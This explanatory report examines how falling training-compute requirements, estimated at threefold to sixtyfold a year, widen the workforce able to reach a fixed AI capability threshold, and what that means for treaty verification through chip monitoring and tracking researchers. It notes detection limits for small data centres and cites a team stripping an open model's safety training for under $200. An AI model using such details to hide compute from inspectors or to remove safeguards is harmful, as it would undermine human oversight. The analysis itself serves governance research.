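# How falling compute requirements enlarge the workforce able to cross a fixed AI capability threshold

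## What it means to cross a capability threshold, and why treaties might monitor people

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which an AI model is considered dangerous, regardless of the resources used to build it. Suppose governments agree to forbid any model above such a threshold. In the year they sign, perhaps a handful of companies have the chips, money and staff to build one. But engineers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power, so a few years later a mid-sized firm could do it, and after that a university group. The number of people able to break the ban goes up every year, even though its wording stays the same.

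*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans. The four authors, all at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Under the treaty, officials would control chips, interview AI researchers and keep track of where they work. How well they could monitor researchers depends a good deal on how many there are.

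GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is a small and by now harmless example of the pattern. OpenAI announced the model but declined to release it, fearing that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company admitted that some researchers could already reproduce the result. It hoped only to limit the initial set of organisations that might do so, and to gain time for discussion. Later that year two master's students at Brown University, with no experience in language modelling, trained their own version using about $50,000 worth of cloud compute supplied by Google (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*). By January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 evaluations after three hours on a single eight-chip machine, for roughly $73, according to his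 post reproduced in Willison (2026). Some of the fall in cost comes from faster and cheaper chips rather than better methods, but this hardly matters for counting who can do it, because a student can now afford a project that once needed a sponsor.

### Compute, training and two kinds of threshold

Compute is the computation used to train or run a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one elementary step of arithmetic. FLOP measures total work, while FLOPS, or FLOP/s, measures the speed of a chip or cluster of chips. Because chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that, on fairly optimistic assumptions, sixteen H100s would perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in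 two years.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training refines the model with far less compute but a lot of labour. Developers may fine-tune the model on specialised data, reward it for good answers (reinforcement learning), or train it to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model (distillation).

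Running a finished model is called inference, and it takes far fewer chips than training. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Developers can also get better answers by letting a model compute longer on each task, which is known as inference scaling.

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Advanced open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by a team that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter open model for under $200.

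A compute threshold is a rule that applies to training runs or models above a stated number of FLOP. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) records that, as of early 2025, regulators who set thresholds specifically for AI had mostly chosen this kind. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, has one at 10²⁵ FLOP. Officials can count FLOP before a training run finishes, when there is no finished model to test. But compute is only a proxy for what people worry about. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper in favour of compute thresholds, concedes that better training methods would soon make any fixed number outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that early rules covered pre-training compute, and that reinforcement learning and longer inference have since come to matter more.

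Algorithmic efficiency drives this. It is the amount of capability that a unit of training compute yields, given current algorithms and data. The research group Epoch AI explains it with a graph of capability against training compute, on which a better method moves the whole curve to the left. Much of the gain may come from better data, so "algorithmic" is a bit of a misnomer. Catch-up progress is the resulting fall in the minimum compute that any developer needs to match an existing capability. Models trained just below a fixed FLOP limit also become more capable each year.

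If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP now will take *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three, the bottom of Barnett's range. Their proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s outside monitored sites. At threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years. The time needed to train it on sixteen unmonitored H100s would fall from two years to a week.

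### Why monitor people as well as chips

That trend is why the draft treaty restricts research as well as training. If governments cap compute but leave algorithms alone, capability keeps rising. But a ban on research is only effective if the parties can check that nobody is doing the research, and monitoring chips does little to help with that. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the hardware used to develop each. A cap of eight H100s would still have allowed half of them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

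Scher notes that, according to practitioners, many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. Someone who wants to push the frontier will therefore probably need a bigger and more visible machine eventually.

Even a bigger machine can be hard to detect. Satellite analysts recognise a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that they can do so reliably only above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents. At a tenth of that size, the chillers look like those of a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. The 10-megawatt limit is based on a single open-source classifier, which found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites.

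The second argument for monitoring people is that those who work in a facility generally have some idea of what it is for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work. These need little preparation, while the three that rely on chips or on devices attached to them still face unsolved technical problems. But nobody knows how well the people-based methods would work, because that depends on how many people are in on a secret and how loyal they are. Falling compute requirements make this problem worse. A small site employs few people and leaves fewer traces, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe, so there is less evidence from people as well as less heat to detect.

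Scher and colleagues also think the people with the skills to contribute to frontier research likely number only in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough that governments might monitor a significant fraction of them.

The people-based monitoring discussed below mostly uses four methods. In interviews, international inspectors question researchers about their work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends holding these in neutral places, with guarantees of privacy and safety. Employment tracking records where people with relevant experience work, so that officials notice when several of them drop out of sight. Embedded auditors work inside high-risk organisations and watch for forbidden projects. Whistleblower channels let insiders report violations, with protection such as asylum if needed. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and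 Barten compared, five include whistleblower protections, four include interviews or other human intelligence, and only two would monitor researchers' employment.

### Advancing the frontier and crossing a fixed line

The rarity argument is only about people who can do something new. Barnett says the population "capable of meaningfully advancing the frontier" is small for now. Reproducing an existing capability is easier, and a different set of people can do it.

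The Brown students adapted the code of an existing language model, Grover, instead of inventing a new kind of model. They changed its training objective to match GPT-2's, kept nearly all of its settings, and rebuilt the training data from OpenAI's description. They knew from the start that this could work because OpenAI had already done it. They also made the job easier for those who came next by putting their dataset online. It was downloaded about 1.2 million times in February 2023 alone, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

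Distillation further reduces the work needed to reach a threshold. It requires an existing teacher model, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art, but it can speed up the spread of advanced capabilities, even from models whose weights are secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. When a model's weights are public, a newcomer can skip pre-training and start from a file of around a terabyte.

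The number of people able to reach a fixed AI capability can grow quickly without a matching growth in the number able to work at the frontier, because the cost of any particular past achievement falls while the cost of frontier work rises. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and in Barnett's catalogue the compute used for the resource-intensive innovations doubled each year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) names two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given capability as its cost falls. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more capability. In the paper's illustration, a large investor reaches a capability first and is well past it by the time a mid-sized investor gets there.

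The group that treaty parties should worry about depends on where the threshold lies. If it lies beyond everything built so far, as superintelligence does, only people who can advance the frontier can cross it, and their small number is reassuring. Once somebody crosses it, the threshold is behind the frontier, and catch-up progress starts to increase the number of people who can cross it.

The draft treaty already has one such threshold. Its training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP was below the compute used for models that existed when it was written, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. Repeating DeepSeek-R1's training would therefore break the treaty without advancing the state of the art. Barnett would also restrain weaker systems if they could speed up AI research, which would put the threshold even closer to what people have already built. The number of frontier researchers is thus a decent guide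 to how many people could break the research ban, but a poor one for the training ban.

All of this assumes that humans do the research. Scher expects AI systems to conduct a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force. Once they can do this work, a covert project needs compute and a copy of the right model, but hardly any experts for inspectors to interview.

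### The capable workforce and the covered workforce

The capable workforce consists of people with both the skill and the access to compute needed to take a model across the capability threshold. When the compute requirement falls, the workforce grows because more people with the skill can cross the threshold using machines they already have access to. Chip controls shrink the workforce by excluding even excellent engineers if they have no access to unmonitored chips.

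The covered workforce is the set of people an agreement subjects to declaration, interviews or monitoring. Under Article IX of the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could interview and track researchers who used to work on restricted topics or who now work in adjacent areas. Selecting people by what they have worked on suits a small community of frontier specialists, but it suits the second group much less. A list of experienced language-model researchers in 2019 would have missed both of the Brown students, and it would have included many people who were not capable because they had no cluster to train on.

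Efficiency gains enlarge the capable workforce without anyone's decision, while the covered workforce grows only when officials widen the criteria or add names. The draft lets its research-control body redefine restricted research, so coverage could expand. But each expansion takes in more people who do ordinary work, and the widest group, by the draft's rough count, is the millions or tens of millions of people with basic technical knowledge of AI. The alternative is to keep the capable workforce small by restricting access to chips and new methods. The draft also includes such restrictions, but they work only as long as the research ban holds.

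## The theory: how cheaper training turns into more organisations and more people

Somebody has to pay for the chips, so a falling compute requirement enables more people to reach a fixed capability threshold mainly by making it affordable to more organisations. The number of organisations added each year depends on how quickly the cost falls and how many have budgets just below it. Most of the theory comes from research on whether the largest AI companies will keep their lead, but the same model also helps with the question of how many others can reach the threshold.

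### From money to capability

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown model training as two conversions. First, an investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget of *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, where *f*ₕ depends on the price performance of the hardware. Those operations then produce an AI model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ depends on algorithmic efficiency. They call the combined relationship, *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), compute investment efficiency. Because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better, the same *i* yields a higher *p* each year.

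Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the real world, like solving coding problems. Pilz and his co-authors assume that a model gains some "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level. This is a simplification, but a treaty with a capability threshold relies on much the same one.

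Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By 2021, someone with $5 could therefore train that classifier, which is the access effect, and someone with $1,000 could train a better one, which is the performance effect. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, had earlier drawn the same distinction for the amount of data a model needs.

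Pilz and his co-authors then follow three kinds of actor: a large compute investor trying to advance the frontier, a secondary actor such as a small AI company, and an individual or academic group with very little compute. At first, none of them can train a model with Capability X. The large investor can after one round of efficiency gains, the secondary actor can after another, and eventually the individual or academic group can too. But the large investor benefits from the same efficiency gains and has a bigger budget, so by then its models are much better. A company can therefore be the first to reach each new capability and still lose its monopoly on the older ones.

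In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the interval between a capability's first discovery and its wide reproduction the "critical period", which they expect to be short. They point out that the capability spreads even if the leader never shares its model.

The leader's advantage can shrink if performance reaches a ceiling. Software for recognising handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving little to gain from spending more. But in areas like trading or litigation, where only beating the opponent matters, a very small lead can remain valuable.

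### What happens when companies keep secrets

The three-actor example assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that actors can use only models they have trained themselves, and that all three benefit equally from efficiency gains. Pilz and his co-authors later relax each of these assumptions.

The assumption that organisations train their own models fails whenever a developer publishes its model's weights or somebody steals them. The capability then spreads at once, whatever it cost to train, and the theory understates that spread.

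The assumption of equal access probably errs in the other direction. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. According to the extended version of the paper, secret advances spread mainly when employees change jobs, but also through leaks and through other firms making the same discovery. An agreement that tracked where AI researchers work would therefore cover one of the main routes by which the access effect reaches smaller firms.

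Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of the gain is proprietary. They used a regression on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, depended on its training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last. Differences between developers were larger, with the most efficient needing up to 61 times less compute than the baseline group of small developers.

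Mertens and her colleagues also looked at a modest fixed score, 15% after correcting for guessing. Among major developers, the least compute needed to reach it fell 50-fold. Shared and proprietary gains contributed about equally, where "proprietary" includes good datasets and teacher models as well as secret algorithms. That comparison involves just two models, Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, so the even split is a rough estimate. When they included small developers, the fall was close to 8,000-fold, so some of the models that reached this score with the least compute evidently came from small developers.

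### How the number of organisations grows

None of these papers counts the organisations that can afford to cross a given capability threshold. The arithmetic below uses made-up starting numbers to illustrate how that count might grow.

As before, the compute needed to cross the line falls by a factor *g* each year. Suppose the price of a unit of compute also falls, by a factor *h*. The cost of crossing then falls by a factor of *g* × *h*. Suppose also that the number of organisations able to spend at least *B* dollars is proportional to *B*⁻ᵃ. The exponent *a* describes how quickly organisations thin out as budgets get larger. If *a* = 1, ten times as many organisations can spend $1 million as can spend $10 million. If *a* = 0.5, only about three times as many can. The number able to pay then grows each year by a factor of

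(*g* × *h*)ᵃ.

Take *g* = 3 and *h* = 1.3, roughly in line with published estimates. Suppose crossing the threshold costs $100 million today and five organisations can afford it.

| Years from now | Cost of crossing | Organisations able to pay, *a* = 1 | Organisations able to pay, *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | $26 million | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | $6.6 million | 76 | 20 |
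| 3 | $1.7 million | 297 | 39 |

After three years the number is about 59 times larger if *a* = 1 and about 7.7 times larger if *a* = 0.5. The growth therefore depends heavily on *a*, which nobody has measured for AI budgets.

The sizes of ordinary companies offer some guidance on *a*. *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (Axtell, 2001) found an exponent close to 1 for American firms in 1997, both by employees (1.008) and by revenue (1.039). *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions* (Kondo, Lewis and Stella, 2018) used confidential census records, estimated an exponent significantly below 1, and found that a lognormal curve fits better than a power law. On a lognormal curve, *a* gets smaller from giant firms to more typical ones. If AI budgets look like that, the number of organisations grows quickly at first and then more slowly.

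Revenue is a poor measure of how much a firm could put into AI, and AI computing power is highly concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five companies owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But smaller firms can rent chips from them, so they can use more computing power than they own.

Data on AI models suggest a value of *a* even lower than 0.5. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, examined how developers divided training compute among notable models from 2017 to 2023. They grouped the models into tenfold bands of training compute, and each band received about 8 to 13 times as much total compute as the one below it. Since each model in the higher band uses about ten times as much compute, the bands must contain similar numbers of models. That would put *a* close to zero, and each tenfold fall in cost would add a fixed number of newcomers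 instead of multiplying the total. With five organisations in every band, the 59-fold fall in cost would add only about nine.

This figure is probably too low. The dataset includes only models that are highly cited, expensive, widely used, state of the art or historically important, and Kumar and Manning warn that it misses many small ones. An inspector also has to worry about the many organisations that could afford to train a model but have no reason to, and the dataset leaves them out because it counts only models that have been trained.

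The formula can account for secrecy that is permanent or temporary. If half of the efficiency gain, in proportional terms, never leaves the companies that made it, outsiders' efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.7 a year (the square root of 3) instead of 3. At *a* = 1, their number then grows 11-fold in three years instead of 59-fold. If that half leaks after a year instead, outsiders are always a year behind on it, and crossing costs them about 1.7 times what it otherwise would. At *a* = 1, their number at any given time is about 58% of what it would have been, but it still grows 3.9-fold every year. Secrecy that only delays the spread of methods therefore gives a treaty some extra time once, but doesn't slow growth after that.

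### From organisations to people

A first estimate of the capable workforce is the number of organisations times the team size each one needs, minus the double-counting of people who work for two firms or have moved between them. If a project needs 200 people, five organisations give a workforce of 1,000. After three years at *a* = 1, 297 organisations would give about 59,000, or 47,000 if a fifth are double-counted. At *a* = 0.5, the workforce would be about 6,000 after the same deduction.

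The larger figure may well be impossible, because the organisations could not find enough staff. Pilz and his co-authors note that money for compute does not guarantee a powerful model, since training at scale is a hard engineering problem that requires talented researchers. If only 20,000 people in the world have the skills, the workforce stops at 20,000, and only 100 organisations can field a full team of 200, however many have the money. In general:

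capable workforce = the smaller of (trained people) and (organisations × team size × share left after removing overlap).

The workforce, or the number of projects it could run, can grow in three ways. One is that more organisations can pay for training, as in the table.

Cheaper training also means that each project needs fewer people. For a given number of organisations, smaller teams mean a smaller total workforce. But they also let in organisations that had the money and could never have hired 200 specialists. The same pool of people can also form more teams. For example, 20,000 people could form 100 teams of 200 or 1,000 teams of 20. Inspectors then have more possible projects to look for, and fewer people know about each one.

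The remaining channel is a reduction in the skill each person needs. Public code, better tools or AI systems that do part of the engineering can enable an ordinary programmer to do the work, which enlarges the pool of qualified people. Once many organisations can afford the compute, the workforce grows only as fast as that pool, so this channel becomes the most important one to track.

Cheaper training probably helps with all three, not just the cost. Large runs are difficult partly because they have to be spread over many chips without creating bottlenecks. A run that needs fewer chips avoids some of that difficulty, and presumably needs fewer of the specialists who deal with it.

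### Will small developers catch up?

The illustration leaves out what the leaders do. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that small developers will nearly catch up with them. They compare a "meek" developer whose training budget stays at $1,000 with a leader whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows 3.57-fold every year. For both developers, cheaper hardware multiplies effective compute by 1.4 a year and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8, so the meek developer's effective compute still grows 3.9-fold a year.

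The leader's effective compute grows much faster, but returns diminish. In the scaling law that Gundlach and his colleagues use, a model's loss, or average prediction error, falls towards a floor as compute grows. Ten times the compute removes only about 30% of the loss above that floor. By their formula, the gap in loss between the two developers widens for a little over three years, until it equals about a quarter of the above-floor loss they both started with. It then narrows, and by year ten it is about a tenth of that starting loss, even though the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much.

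The timing depends heavily on the scaling law used, and with an older one the gap would keep widening for about ten years. Among real models, those within a fixed price range have converged quickly on the best available, but the gap looked constant or even growing when Gundlach and his colleagues used parameter count as a rough proxy for training compute. They call the data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model things not in human text, or for contests in which a rival searches for situations its opponent has never seen.

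A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that whether the gap closes depends on the measure of capability. If the measure has an upper bound, like a test score out of 100, the gap always closes eventually. If it has none, under mild conditions the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. Chess engines may keep improving more or less indefinitely, and the best will stay ahead of the rest. But any budget smartphone can now beat the world champion, so the gap has closed for someone who only wants to beat humans.

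### Do the leaders respond by spending more?

The opposing argument is that efficiency gains encourage the leading developers to spend more, which keeps them ahead. After the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model with about a tenth of the usual compute, Epoch AI argued that demand for AI chips would rise, although many commentators predicted a fall. Very large training runs become more lucrative when each unit of compute yields a better model. Cheaper AI services also attract more customers, and serving them takes more chips.

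Supporters of this view often cite the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. Epoch AI's essay treats the analogy as weak. Greater efficiency has often raised total consumption of water, but more economical cars mostly save fuel. The outcome depends on whether buyers move money from other things into AI as it gets cheaper. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand for reasoning models is practically unlimited, because more compute keeps improving their answers.

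There is some support for both possibilities in the history of computers. They grew from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, while the price of computation collapsed. Then the market became saturated and their share declined. Epoch AI expects the same to happen to AI if progress stalls at chatbots, but not if AI can replace human labour on a large scale.

So far the leaders have not cut back. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release and is on course for $770 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This is enough to reject the claim that efficiency must reduce spending, but it does not show that efficiency caused the increase, since revenue and investor enthusiasm grew over the same years. The spending seems to be what keeps the leaders ahead. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the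 compute behind the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold, enough by itself to account for the whole improvement in the top score.

### Why the gap matters little for a fixed line

Both arguments could be right, with the leaders far ahead on some measures and level with everyone else on others. But the gap mostly doesn't affect when a developer can cross a fixed capability threshold. Suppose a developer has $1 million and the threshold costs $100 million to cross today. If the cost falls 3.9-fold a year, the developer can cross it in about three years and five months, whether the leading company is by then spending $1 billion or $100 billion.

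Small developers can cross a fixed capability threshold without catching up with larger ones, as long as they keep improving on a fixed budget. Only this part of the meek-models argument is needed here. Fogelson and colleagues apply it to dangerous capabilities such as reliably helping a user to reproduce a software vulnerability. Once a model can do that, further improvement may add little to the harm, and many small developers may eventually build such a model. Keeping methods secret slows them down but does not stop them, provided some progress is shared. The argument is weaker for dangers with no natural threshold, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit at once or the ability to adapt to active defenders.

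The leaders' spending still has some indirect influence. If the line is beyond today's frontier, more spending helps somebody cross it sooner. Leaders also pay for research that others later copy, which raises *g*. But Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and if they bid up the price of chips, they would lower *h* for everyone else.

The rebound argument would matter much more if it also applied to smaller firms. If organisations of every size raised their AI budgets by half each year because AI had become more useful, the 59-fold increase over three years at *a* = 1 would become 200-fold.

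A treaty that capped training runs could end the race between the leaders. But the access effect would continue as long as chips and algorithms kept improving, so during a long pause more and more actors would become able to build the models the pause was meant to prevent. Pilz and his co-authors think that stopping them might take global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and that even this might not fully work.

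## Statistical estimates of how fast the required compute and its price fall

In the illustration above, we assumed that each year the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 3 (*g* = 3) and the price of a unit of compute falls by a factor of 1.3 (*h* = 1.3). Chip prices provide a fairly good check on *h*. It is much harder to determine *g*, and published estimates range from 1.1 to 300.

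Nearly all of these estimates are observational. Researchers record the release dates, training compute and test scores of existing models, then estimate the rate in one of two ways. One is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line through them, whose slope is the rate. The other is to fit an equation relating compute, capability and time to all the models at once. Line-fitting needs few assumptions, but each line usually rests on a handful of models. Equation-fitting uses more of the data, but its estimate can be far off if the equation is wrong.

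### Fitting an equation

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They gathered over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, which measured how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and from an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They started from a standard scaling law,

*L* = *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ,

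where *L* is the model's prediction error, *N* is its number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. (The full law adds a floor that the error cannot go below, but their data could not pin it down.) To represent better methods, they replaced *N* with *N*eʳᵗ and *D* with *D*eˢᵗ, so that each parameter and each word of text counts for more as the years *t* go by. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so the compute needed for a given error halves every ln 2/(*r* + *s*) years.

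In the version of the equation that Ho and his co-authors prefer, the required compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range. Ho and his co-authors tried about 90 versions, and pooling the ten best gave a similar halving time but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

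Their trend, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, implies a 22,000-fold saving. They did not observe a saving that large in their data, and they warn against concluding that extremely small models can match much larger ones. The estimate covers only pre-training and ends before developers began training models to reason at length.

The equation assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good methods. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this could bias the result a lot, because developers decide how much data to use after they have seen how good their methods are. Suppose a company with excellent methods is already ahead and doesn't bother to collect more data. Its model does well on little data, so the fit understates how much data helps. The estimate expresses each year's improvement as the extra data that would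 have had the same effect, so understating the effect of data makes that amount larger and inflates the rate of progress.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction if the developers with the best methods have the largest datasets. In Whitfill's simulations, where true progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the bias.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 figure is too high. The exponent β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed, but about 0.04 in the fit by Ho and colleagues. Taken at face value, this gap means they overstated the exponential growth rate about ninefold, and the required compute falls only about 1.1-fold a year. Whitfill calls this calculation a first pass because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset.

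A newer version of the method has a similar weak point. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the required compute falls by a factor of e to the power Δ*b*/*k*. Everything therefore depends on *k*, the amount of capability that extra compute buys when methods stay the same. They estimated it from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold fall each year and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Their central estimate is sixfold, with a range of 1 to 50.

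### Drawing lines through the cheapest models

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought line-fitting was more intuitive. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For scores spaced five points apart on the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had each reached that score with less compute than any earlier model.

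The median line falls 16-fold a year, so the required compute halves every 2.9 months. Scher also averaged the slopes, giving more weight to the levels with better data. The weighted average is 57-fold a year, which Scher rounds to 60, or a halving every two months.

The estimated fall in required compute varies greatly between the individual lines. At a score of 50 it is twofold a year, based on two models released about a month apart. At 45 it is 30,000-fold a year. The first model on that line is xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic reached the same level with far less compute about a week later, which is too soon for new inventions to explain the difference.

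Only three of the lines cover more than two years, and their slopes range from 9-fold to 16-fold. These three are probably the most informative, although they may be too steep as well. They all start at GPT-4 because the dataset lacks weaker early models with known compute, and a low score in 2023 surely required less compute than GPT-4 used.

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ and did better on the tests. That is an 11-fold reduction in training compute, or about 46-fold a year. But the newer model reasons before it answers, and it produced about seven times as much text on the index. At the prices Scher considered most realistic, running the index cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one. Some of the compute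 had therefore moved from training to use. This shift doesn't explain the whole reduction, since the two models' performance was also very close before post-training.

Taking other research into account, Scher expected the required compute to fall 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, had scored about 66 on the index in September 2025. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would reach 65 with around 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten.

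In the comments, one critic argued that the method was unreliable because its results ranged from near 1 to many trillions, depending on the capability level and the choice of data. The critic also suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models widely thought to have used compute wastefully, were driving the result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the objection about those models. Other objections remained, including that developers tune later models more closely to benchmarks, that test questions leak into training data, and that reasoning models shift costs from training to use.

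The two ended up with similar views. The critic agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress and made a rival forecast of about 3 × 10²³ FLOP for the same score, a 13-fold fall in a year. But the critic thought real catch-up progress would be slower than the test scores suggested.

### A best guess of tenfold

Anson Ho, a lead author of both equation-fitting papers, reviewed the literature for Epoch AI in February 2026 and gave a range of 1.1-fold to 300-fold, which includes the error bars of the individual studies. Some of the lines give even stranger results. For example, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 a month after it with about a fifth of the compute, equivalent to a roughly 240 million-fold reduction a year. Ho also calls Whitfill's criticism potentially devastating for the 2024 paper, and now gives that paper's threefold estimate a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64,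 calculated with updated data.

Ho's own best guess is that the required compute falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times, including post-training. Ho based this on judgement, not calculation, and says it might change from day to day. It would mean that DeepSeek-V3 was about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to believe unless better data accounts for much of the gain.

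Still, Ho thinks the required compute probably falls several-fold each year, because different methods produce estimates in that range. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho puts the implied rate at two- to fivefold a year.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measured catch-up progress, whereas other researchers want to know how much better the leading models would get if compute stopped growing. Catch-up can be faster, because followers know that the goal is achievable and can learn from the leader's model. It can also look faster if the first model to reach a capability level used more compute than it needed.

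Distillation makes this difference larger. DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from the larger BERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute spent on the teacher. Because of that omission, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models in 2025, while Scher included them. Including them makes sense for a threshold that somebody has already crossed, provided that newcomers can access the model that crossed it. For a threshold beyond today's frontier, there is no teacher yet, so estimates that exclude distillation are a better guide.

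Missing data on post-training can bias an estimate in either direction. A study of pre-training alone can underestimate how fast the required compute falls, because it misses the improvements from post-training. A study that tests finished models but counts only their pre-training compute can overestimate the fall, because the newest models appear to have used less compute than they did. Scher thinks post-training used less than 10% of the pre-training compute for most of the models in the dataset, with exceptions such as Grok 4. Developers publish too little for anyone to estimate a reliable trend.

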